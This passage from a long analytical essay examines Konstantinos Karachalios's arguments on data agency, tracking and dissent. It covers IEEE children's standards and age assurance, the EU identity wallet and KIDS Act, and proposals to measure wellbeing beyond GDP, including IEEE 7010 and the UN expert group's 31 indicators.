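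The EU digital identity wallet, a phone app for storing official documents, is the largest attempt to put this into general use. EU law requires the wallet to support selective disclosure. Services that rely on it must register what data they intend to request, and may not request more. Member states had until 24 December 2026 to offer it, but Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that 24 of the 27 would miss the deadline. By December, a Latvian official was saying that practically no country would meet it, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026).

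Even a finished wallet would do only part of what Karachalios wants. It would limit what a person's documents reveal but not what her browser reveals, so a shop could accept a discreet proof of age on a page full of trackers. Browsers that block trackers help, but she would have to combine the tools herself.

### What people get in return

Reese objected that the internet gives people power. He said Americans in the 1960s had three television news channels and perhaps one local paper, and now they have a million sources. Karachalios replied, "I didn't speak about concentration", and said he was talking about the loss of data agency and a new kind of manipulation. This was a little unfair to Reese, because Karachalios had just complained of "monopolistic situations" on the internet. But Karachalios's main point stands, since the same phone that lets a woman speak to thousands of people can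 also report her movements. He accepted that networks can help people free themselves, as with Taiwan's democratic activists, but thought such cases almost exceptional.

Reese then raised an idea from an earlier guest, Jared Ficklin, that privacy is a short-lived product of the industrial city, because people used to live in villages of 300 where everybody knew everything about everybody. Karachalios answered that villagers know a lot about each other but never everything. He makes a better reply in his essay, where he says that today's watchers are hidden. Villagers knew about each other's drinking and debts, and none of them could search a neighbour's last ten years. Villages were also hard places for dissenters, and many people left for the city because nobody knew them there, so Reese's history supports the link between privacy and dissent.

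Alan Winfield told the Lords that people had made a "Faustian pact" with the big AI companies, which give them search engines, translation and social networks in exchange for their data. Unlike Karachalios, he gave proper weight to what people receive. The comparison is imperfect because Faust knew what he was agreeing to, and many people, as Winfield added, do not understand how companies use their data. Lord Hollick pointed out that the pact does not cover medical records, since a patient who sees a doctor has not agreed to trade anything. Free services also do not have to depend on tracking, since a site can advertise boots beside an article about hiking without knowing who is reading it.

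The writer Evgeny Morozov raised a different kind of objection in a long review of Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) for *The Baffler*. Zuboff argued that companies take records of behaviour as free raw material, turn them into predictions and sell the predictions to advertisers. Morozov replied that this makes tracking look like a departure from a healthier capitalism. In his view, companies gather data when it helps them beat competitors and make profits, as they would do anything else that helped, and a ban on tracking would leave most of their power intact.

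The Council on Extended Intelligence adopted Zuboff's term in its 2019 report, but Karachalios himself is closer to Morozov, because he blames a "turbo-capitalism" that seeks only growth. Morozov's objection applies less to his diagnosis than to his remedies. A software agent would stop an online marketplace from learning the customer's birth date, but the marketplace could still squeeze the shoemaker and overwork the warehouse staff. Data agency would still be worth having, because a publicly owned platform could watch dissidents as closely as a private one.

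### Is a tracked person a slave?

Karachalios defines a slave as "a person who does not have agency over his or her identity", meaning that others decide who that person is. He told the Lords that people may live in a golden cage full of gadgets and still be slaves, and he told Reese that "we're there". He said that slaves once wore irons and knew they were slaves, but people who do not know they are slaves cannot revolt.

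The definition does not fit slavery. Frederick Douglass kept learning to read in secret after the man who held him forbade it, so he had some control over what others knew of him, but he was still a slave. His owner could sell him, beat him and take his wages. Calling someone a slave because her phone company sells her location makes the wrong done to Douglass look smaller, since she can quit her job, sue the company and vote for a party that promises to stop the practice.

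"Domination" describes what Karachalios has in mind better than "slavery" does. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if somebody else can interfere with them at will, even if that person is kind and never interferes. This explains what is wrong with the golden cage. A platform that can close a trader's account without giving a reason dominates her, however well it has treated her so far. Domination is also a more practical complaint, because it comes in degrees and laws can reduce it.

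### Data as property or as autonomy

CXI's members agreed that people should control their data but disagreed about why. In their chapter on digital agency in CXI's 2019 report, Katryna Dow, Beeban Kidron and Alpesh Shah start from the "digital twin", the partial copy of a person that builds up as she pays by card, takes a bus or listens to music. They argue that people have rights over their bodies and belongings but few over this copy.

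Pentland wanted to extend ownership rights to personal data, "so people can stand in the marketplace and negotiate". He said these rights are often shared and concern control over what happens to the data and who receives the value, unlike ownership of a bicycle. Kidron thought that talk of property followed the companies' way of thinking, and preferred to see the issue as "a struggle for autonomy from commercially driven human outcomes". She thought people needed control over the purposes for which others exploit data more than control over the data itself.

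Suppose a company offers a man five pounds a month for his location data. If data is property, the main questions are whether he understood the offer and got a fair price. If the concern is autonomy, we also have to ask what the company will do with the data, and whether he would have agreed if he didn't need the money. The sale may affect other people too, since his movements show where his girlfriend lives.

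Dow, Kidron and Shah leave the question open. They write that human rights have corrected imbalances of power better than the distribution of assets has, which supports Kidron's approach, but they also describe digital agency as a currency that people can exchange. Karachalios's view is closer to Kidron's. He told Reese that his question goes "far beyond privacy", because privacy is only about "me", and he asked the Lords to keep publicly generated data in public hands so that doctors could study diseases without exposing patients. Kidron's approach also fits Karachalios's political argument better, because dissent would be no safer if every citizen sold their privacy at a fair price.

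### Why he puts children first

Consent fails most clearly with children, because a nine-year-old could not understand the terms even if she read them, which many adults do not. Karachalios writes in his essay that companies gather data about children from birth and treat them as "consenting adults" online. He quotes Kidron, the founder of 5Rights, as saying that "children are children until maturity, not until they reach for a smartphone".

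His other reason is that, as he told Reese, he had lived most of his life outside this system but his children had not. People who have never known anything else will see tracking as natural rather than as something their parents built in one generation, so they are less likely to resist it. In his 2020 lecture, Karachalios gave "Our Planet and Our Kids" as his version of IEEE's mission.

He told the Lords in 2017 that more than half of the standards projects in IEEE's ethics programme were about data, including children's and students' data. The project on students, P7004, has produced the least. It is meant to give schools and others a certifiable way to govern the data they hold on children. According to IEEE's *Standard for Child and Student Data Governance*, it was authorised in June 2020 and is still a project. StandICT.eu's *IEEE P7004* lists it as under development, with no publication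 date.

### The children's code and IEEE 2089

IEEE 2089, the standard for age-appropriate digital services, has gone much further. It has a source in British law, the Age Appropriate Design Code, which Kidron introduced as an amendment in 2018, according to the biography in Kidron's *Digital Childhood* (2023). The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, wrote the code. CXI proposed in a submission to the ICO that children have their own privacy terms, which machines could read and apply. Companies had to comply with the code from September 2021. In the weeks before, YouTube turned off autoplay by default for teenagers, and TikTok stopped sending them notifications late in the evening.

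In his lecture, Karachalios said the draft of IEEE 2089 was based on the ICO's work. The standard also builds on five principles that 5Rights developed with young people, including the right to remove what they have posted. Kidron was vice chair of the group that wrote it. Karachalios was secretary of the board that approved it but is not listed among the group's members, so its wording is not his. IEEE (2021) published the standard on 30 November 2021 and made it free to read.

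The procedure resembles that of IEEE 7000, but the team must include an advocate for children's rights and must consult children and parents. The text that IEEE (2021) approved requires the company to switch off persuasive features by default and collect only the data needed for what the child is knowingly doing. The company may not profile children for targeted advertising or use tick-box consent. It must also "provide freemium services free for children; do not exchange them for data", which rules out Winfield's pact for anyone under 18.

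For example, a free drawing app could store a girl's pictures because she asked it to, but it could not record her location or offer her extra brushes in return for her contacts. Other clauses are less strict. A company may share children's data if it can demonstrate a "compelling reason", and it need only consider publishing the findings of its first review.

The standard is voluntary, but public bodies have used it. IEEE (2023) announced that the standard had become the core of CWA 18016, a workshop agreement from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Workshop agreements have less standing than full European standards but can lead to them. IEEE Spectrum, the association's magazine, reports that Indonesia used key provisions of IEEE 2089 and the later age-verification standard in its 2025 child-protection regulation, and that Greece drew on IEEE standards for its strategy. These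 reports come from IEEE, and they show more influence on rules than on products.

In March 2024 IEEE authorised a related project on data sharing and addictive design, and in December 2025 it authorised another on AI systems that may affect children.

### "Saving Childhood"

In early 2026, Karachalios returned to the subject in *Saving Childhood*, written with Denia Psarrou, a program director at IEEE SA. They argue that addictive use is a problem of design and not only of parenting. They blame business models that extract attention and features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. They list countries that have acted, from Britain in 2021 to Indonesia and Brazil in 2025. Brazil's law bans manipulative design and the behavioural profiling of children. They conclude that lawmakers in very different political systems are converging.

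The article's list makes progress look smoother than it was. It presents California's 2022 law as an early success but doesn't mention that a federal judge blocked it on free speech grounds in 2023 and again in 2025. The article also welcomes Chinese measures, in force from March 2026, that classify online information which may harm minors. These measures control content, and the state that enforces them watches its citizens closely and punishes dissent. By Karachalios's own argument, such a state endangers children who will one day want to be political actors. The article leaves that argument out and relies on health, development and rights, which may be why it can include China. It also calls IEEE SA's guidance "neutral", which makes his use of that word in the earlier essay look less like a slip.

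### Checking ages without collecting more data

A service that treats children differently has to know which users are children. IEEE 2089 describes two main methods, age verification and age estimation. Verification relies on identity documents or other verified sources, while estimation can analyse how a person behaves or moves and compare them with users of known age. Verification may involve giving a company a passport, and estimation is a form of the tracking that the standard is meant to restrain. Adults have to be checked too. According to UNICEF, one in three internet users is under 18, so a site with a typical mix of users would check two adults for every child.

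IEEE responded with a second standard, IEEE 2089.1, which it published in May 2024 and lists as active (IEEE, 2024). The standard sets four levels of confidence, called asserted, standard, enhanced and strict, and adds rules on privacy and data security, according to 5Rights Foundation's *IEEE 2089.1-2024*. A site can therefore ask for weaker proof of age where less is at stake. A British body, the Age Check Certification Scheme, runs the certification programme that IEEE launched in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *ACCS partners with IEEE on certification program for 2089.1 age assurance standard*. Certification can show that a system meets these rules, but it does not make the age check necessary. IEEE 2089 also allows a company to offer everyone a service that is fit for children instead of sorting users by age. That protects privacy best, though it would not work for a gambling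 site.

In September 2026, the European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, which would bar children under 13 from opening social media accounts and set further limits for those under 15 (LaCasse, *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*). The EU plans to enforce the ban with a free app that confirms users' ages without revealing their identities, according to CNA's *How the EU's age-verification app for children would work* (2026).

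This applies the shoe-shop principle to age, since the site learns only that she is old enough. But a proof that hides her name from the site may not hide it from whoever issued the proof. If the issuer could see where she used it, a government would have a list of which citizens had joined which networks, and an adult who wanted to criticise that government anonymously would have good reason to stay off them.

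## Measuring wellbeing instead of growth

In the 5Rights essay, Karachalios treats the loss of privacy as one of several dangers caused by an economy that pursues growth above everything else. Futurists use "singularity" for a hypothetical moment when computers take control from people. Karachalios instead lists five singularities that he thinks have arrived or are close. Three are threats: nuclear weapons tied to ever more complex computers, a rapidly warming planet, and the new power of those who track everyone else. The other two are possible remedies. One is the revolt of children who no longer trust adults with their future. The other comes from the American designer Buckminster Fuller, who declared some fifty years earlier that technology could meet everyone's needs, and so "War is obsolete".

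Karachalios attributes the gap between Fuller's vision and the present to an economic system whose single "currency" is exponential growth. He writes that the future of humanity is an "externality" to this system. An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a deal, as when a factory's waste poisons a village downstream. As evidence, he points to very rich people who obstruct environmental protection and deny that humans are warming the planet, and asks how else anyone could explain their behavior.

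Self-interest explains it more simply. A coal mine owner loses money if his country switches to wind power, even if the economy grows faster afterwards. Capitalism also does little to explain the nuclear threat, since one side in the arms race was a communist state.

Fuller was right that there is enough to go round, at least for basic needs. The world now produces roughly $14,000 worth of goods and services per person each year, so an equal share would end extreme poverty. Growth produced this abundance, though, so Karachalios can reasonably object to growth as the purpose of an economy, but hardly to growth itself. People also fight over land, faith and power even when they have enough to eat.

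### Productivity and pay

In 2017 Lord Swinfen asked at the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence whether AI would widen economic disparities. Winfield replied that productivity had risen for decades while wages stagnated, and that this "can only be because of automation". Karachalios agreed and cited "the famous curve", in which productivity has climbed since information technology arrived in the 1970s but middle incomes have not. He said fewer and fewer people were accumulating the wealth and the power. He wanted to regulate only "the outcome and the distribution", not the production of technology.

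The best-known version of the curve comes from the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank close to the trade unions. It calculates that US productivity rose by 61.8 per cent between 1979 and 2020, while a typical worker's hourly pay rose by 17.5 per cent. The economist Martin Feldstein argued in 2008 that pay had kept up with productivity if one counted benefits such as health insurance and used the same price index to adjust both for inflation. However, he measured average pay, which rises when executives earn more. The typical worker's pay did fall behind productivity, though the size of the gap depends on the measure.

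Economists disagree more about the cause. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo attribute 50 to 70 per cent of the change in America's wage structure since 1980 to the automation of routine work. The Economic Policy Institute mainly blames policy, including high unemployment, weaker unions and the terms of international trade. Both could be partly right, because workers without a union have little power to bargain over a new machine. Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers found that typical pay still tended to grow faster in years when productivity did, which suggests something other than productivity growth was holding pay down.

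Winfield's "only", which Karachalios agreed with, is therefore too strong. But Karachalios's complaint about growth does not depend on the cause. Total output rose a great deal, and a person on a middle income received little of the increase.

### What GDP counts

Neither the essay nor that answer mentions gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the goods and services a country produces in a period. The Council on Extended Intelligence (CXI), which he helped to lead, argues against it explicitly. The council's *A Vision for Responsible Participant Design* calls GDP "insufficient" as a measure of prosperity and warns that, in an economy focused on short-term returns, intelligent machines are likely to increase inequality. The council based its priorities on his 2017 OECD paper, so the idea probably came from him, although the council chose the wording.

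GDP leaves out most unpaid work. Two mothers who each look after their own toddler add nothing to it. If each paid the other £80 a day to mind the other's child, GDP would rise by £160 a day, although the children would get no more care. Jakobsdóttir and Sturgeon (2026), who used to lead the governments of Iceland and Scotland, point out in *Countries Need to Look Beyond GDP* that GDP rises when people fell a forest or clean up an oil spill, but not when they leave the forest standing.

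In their chapter on indicators for the Council on Extended Intelligence's 2019 report, Sara Rendtorff-Smith and Vikash Mansinghka write that GDP ignores who receives the income and does not separate activity that improves lives from activity that harms them. Hruy Tsegaye, a council member from Ethiopia, recalled that his country's economy grew fast under a tyrannical government whose people were unhappy. His example is a fair warning that growth can hide unhappiness, but Ethiopia also cut the death rate of children under five by two-thirds between 1990 and 2012, and a poor country needs money for clinics and vaccines.

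GDP also misses benefits, most clearly those of free online services. Economists could try to correct this by asking people how much money they would accept to give up a service and adding that amount to output, but the result can misrepresent wellbeing. In an experiment published in 2020, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks. The typical user wanted about $100 to do so, yet those who left reported slightly higher wellbeing than those who stayed. Adding Facebook to GDP at the users' own price would have recorded a large gain where people were, on average, slightly worse off. This is better evidence for Karachalios's view than anything he cites himself, because it measures what people will pay for separately from what does them good.

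### Six features and a Canadian example

CXI wants better indicators that take account of future generations and let communities with different values help decide what counts. The indicators should reveal the inequality that averages hide, and connect the wellbeing of individuals, communities and whole societies. They should cover people's freedom and hope for the future as well as their basic needs. CXI also wants researchers to use new kinds of data and interpret old data in new ways.

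The chapter prints sixteen graphs of invented data to show how a summary statistic can mislead. The correlation between two quantities is exactly 0.5 in every graph, but in one the points form a curve, in another they form two separate clusters, and in a third a single extreme case produces the whole correlation. The warning applies to wellbeing indicators as much as to GDP. Letting communities choose their own measures also makes international comparison hard, because two communities that choose different measures cannot easily tell which of them is doing better.

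The chapter uses Canada to illustrate the first feature. Comprehensive wealth is everything a country can draw on in future, including its buildings, natural resources and people's skills. According to a footnote, Canada's GDP grew more than five times as fast as its comprehensive wealth between 1980 and 2015. The footnote gives a growth rate for GDP per person of 1.3 per cent a year, but applies it to the years from 2009 to 2015. If that rate had held for all 35 years, which is close to Canada's actual record, output per person would have risen by about 57 per cent (1.013^35 ≈ 1.57). If wealth per person had grown a fifth as fast, at 0.26 per cent a year, it would have risen by less than 10 per cent (1.0026^35 ≈ 1.095). Canadians would not have become poorer, but they would have added little to the wealth they can draw on in future.

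According to the footnote, Canada's marketable natural assets, such as minerals, timber and farmland, also fell by 17 per cent per person because of physical depletion. But the population grew by more than 40 per cent in that time, which alone would have cut the amount per person by about 30 per cent. By this arithmetic, the total went up, so depletion cannot be the whole explanation.

CXI's aim of "complementing or extending" existing measures is much weaker than replacing GDP, and weaker than Karachalios's essay requires. If the problem is an economy whose purpose is growth, better national statistics will not fix it, because company directors are trying to raise profits, not GDP. Kate Raworth, an economist on the council, saw this and wanted to examine the institutions that make societies depend on endless growth.

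### IEEE 7010 and the sleepless users

IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, a volume of principles for intelligent systems, recommends that designers treat an increase in human wellbeing as a primary criterion of success. Its chapter on wellbeing argues that they should measure this with established indicators. IEEE 7010, published in 2020 and aimed at companies, turns this advice into a procedure. It is a "recommended practice", IEEE's term for guidance rather than requirements. Daniel Schiff and colleagues, including John Havens, who ran IEEE's ethics initiative, introduced it in a paper the same year.

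The team first works out who will use the product and who else it will affect, and consults them. It then chooses indicators from twelve areas of life, including health, work, community, the environment and life satisfaction. It borrows questions from established surveys where possible, so it can compare its users with the general population. It collects data before the launch to establish a baseline, and again afterwards. It studies the changes, revises the product and repeats the process for as long as the product is in use.

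Suppose a company wants its video feed to play the next clip automatically. Before the change, its users sleep an average of seven hours and ten minutes. Three months later, revenue has risen by 8 per cent and users sleep 25 minutes less. The company's accounts would show only the revenue. Comparison with the baseline shows the lost sleep but not its cause, since many users might be students with exams. So the company turns the feature on for a random half of its users and finds that only they sleep less. It then stops autoplay at eleven at night. Users regain most of the lost sleep, and the company keeps about half of the extra revenue.

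The company could also have kept the feature as it was. The procedure does not specify how much revenue an hour of sleep is worth, and a company that suspects a problem can leave sleep off its list of indicators. IEEE 7000 has the same weakness, though it requires more of a company.

There is little public evidence that companies use it. Schiff and other co-authors have worked through how an impact assessment of this kind could apply to AI in forest restoration, but their demonstration doesn't show a firm giving up revenue. The IEEE Standards Association has since supported work on the environment as well, including *Strong Sustainability by Design* (2023), a draft for public comment written by volunteer committees. It includes a chapter on economics and sets "Planet Positivity" by 2030 as its goal.

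### Does growth make people happier?

If growth reliably made people happier, GDP would be a decent guide to wellbeing despite its gaps. People in richer countries do report higher life satisfaction. Angus Deaton's 2008 analysis of Gallup surveys from more than a hundred countries implies that average life satisfaction is roughly 0.6 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 10, for each doubling of income per person.

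Richard Easterlin argued in 1974 that a country's people do not become happier over time as it grows richer. One explanation is that people compare themselves with their neighbours, whose incomes also rise. Jansen, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *Beyond GDP*, a review of 65 alternative measures, that income and happiness correlate within and between nations, but that their long-run growth rates have no statistically significant link. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers disputed Easterlin's claim in 2008, finding that satisfaction had generally risen with income, though not in the United States.

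Some of this dispute may arise because incomes double slowly. At 2 per cent growth a year, doubling takes 35 years, so Deaton's figure implies a gain of less than 0.02 points a year. A recession or a change in survey wording could easily hide a trend that small, so failing to find a link over time is weak evidence that there is none.

The same arithmetic does support Karachalios on distribution. Doubling someone's income takes an extra $2,000 a year if they live on $2,000, and an extra $40,000 if they live on $40,000. If each doubling brings the same gain in satisfaction, a dollar does twenty times as much good for the poorer person, even though it adds the same amount to GDP in either case.

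CXI's chapter relies on a more pessimistic study, led by Ida Kubiszewski at the Australian National University. It uses the Genuine Progress Indicator, which starts from consumption, adds benefits such as housework and volunteering, and subtracts social and environmental costs. The university's 2013 announcement, *Economic growth does not produce well-being*, reports that the indicator had been flat or falling since about 1978, based on figures from 17 countries. Yet global life expectancy at birth rose by about ten years between 1978 and 2013. The result depends heavily on the prices the researchers put on pollution and inequality, and other researchers could defend different ones.

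### One number or many

*Using Subjective Well-Being as a Headline Indicator in Dashboards* (Burger, Courchesne and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments should put life satisfaction at the top of their statistics. A dashboard displays many indicators side by side, which lets politicians pick the figures that flatter them. A composite index combines the indicators into one score, but experts have to choose the weights. When people rate their satisfaction with their lives as a whole, each person decides how much the different parts of life count.

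The philosopher Anna Alexandrova warns against such single measures of wellbeing. She thinks wellbeing consists of different things in different settings, so one scale cannot adequately capture both what matters for a small child and what matters for a man nursing his dying wife. Jansen and colleagues mention a related worry, that individual life satisfaction may be a poor measure of wellbeing in collectivist cultures.

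Karachalios has his own reason to be wary of using life satisfaction to guide policy. People content in his golden cage would report high satisfaction, so a government that relied on those scores could miss the harm he cares about most.

A remark he contributed to CXI's chapter offers a way to choose between these proposals. He says that a society must "explicitly set and exercise its 'collective commitments'", because otherwise implicit and often unwanted ones will prevail. He makes the same argument about bias in algorithms. GDP also has weights, since it values everything at its market price and gives unpaid care a weight of nearly zero, but they look like facts. On this view, a composite index is acceptable if the public can see the weights and argue about them. He then quotes Aristotle, who says that people become just by doing just acts, much as they become builders by building, so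 measuring fairness is not enough to make a country fairer.

### Measuring happiness from phone records

CXI's enthusiasm for new data is the oddest part of its chapter. The chapter proposes working with phone companies to use call records, which show who rang whom, when and from where, but not what they said. Researchers have used such records to study migration, segregation and the spread of disease. The chapter also suggests assessing people's mental health from their social media posts, facial expressions, eye movements and heart rate.

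The same council condemns business models that track behaviour and says that widespread surveillance can lead to authoritarianism. The chapter does call for researchers to protect privacy, which is possible for some purposes. A phone company could tell a statistics office how many people travelled between two districts each morning, and leave out any route with only a few travellers. Sharing individual records with the names removed is much less safe. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues showed in 2013 that four approximate places and times could single out 95 per cent of the people in a dataset of 1.5 million phone users.

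Automated assessments of mental health are harder to defend because they are about individuals from the start. A government that could detect hopelessness from people's phones could also find out who was discontented. Karachalios's reasoning about dissent implies that it should not have that power. It could learn most of what it needs to know about national wellbeing from a voluntary survey of a few thousand people.

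### Beyond GDP at the United Nations

Official bodies have moved closer to CXI's position since 2025 and share its modest aim. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) at Cambridge recommends comprehensive wealth accounts to refine GDP, not to replace it. The European Commission's research centre has developed a framework for "sustainable and inclusive wellbeing". Péter Benczúr, one of its coordinators, told Nesvarova (2026) in *A scientist's opinion* that the framework covers both present and future.

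The largest effort is at the United Nations, whose secretary-general appointed the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP in May 2025. The group's *Counting What Counts* (2026) proposes 31 indicators. Five concern peace, human rights and the planet, 14 current wellbeing, six equity, and six the resources a country leaves to the future. The indicators include time spent on unpaid care, loneliness, life satisfaction and the wealth share of the richest 1 per cent. Nearly half come from the UN's existing development goals, so many countries already collect the data. But the figures for several indicators arrive two to four years late, whereas GDP comes out every quarter.

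The experts could not agree on a headline number to set beside GDP. One option they considered was adjusting household income for inequality. A simple method, which goes back to Amartya Sen, multiplies average income by one minus the Gini index. The index runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has it all. Suppose one country has an average income of $40,000 and a Gini index of 0.45, and another has $34,000 and 0.30. The first scores $22,000 and the second $23,800, so the poorer country ranks higher. Someone who cared less about inequality would use a smaller adjustment, which could reverse the order. The group accepts that no method avoids such judgements.

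None of the 31 indicators on the list from the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP measures privacy, press freedom or free elections, a gap that bears directly on Karachalios's politics. The two human rights indicators cover discrimination and intimate partner violence, and the only one about digital technology counts people with computer skills. A state that watched all its citizens and jailed its critics could do well on this dashboard if it also provided clean water, safe streets and good schools. The group notes that many people it consulted advised against politically sensitive indicators, which may explain the omission. The omission also makes the list easier for authoritarian governments to accept.

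Some governments already use measures of this kind. Britain tracks 59 wellbeing indicators through the Treasury's guidance on judging public spending, and Mexico has mapped 21 of the group's 31, according to the United Nations (2026). Member states still disagree on whether to have no headline number, a few, or a single index. On 10 November 2026 the UN announced that talks were resuming under Spain and Malaysia to negotiate a General Assembly resolution, which would not oblige governments to change their budgets.
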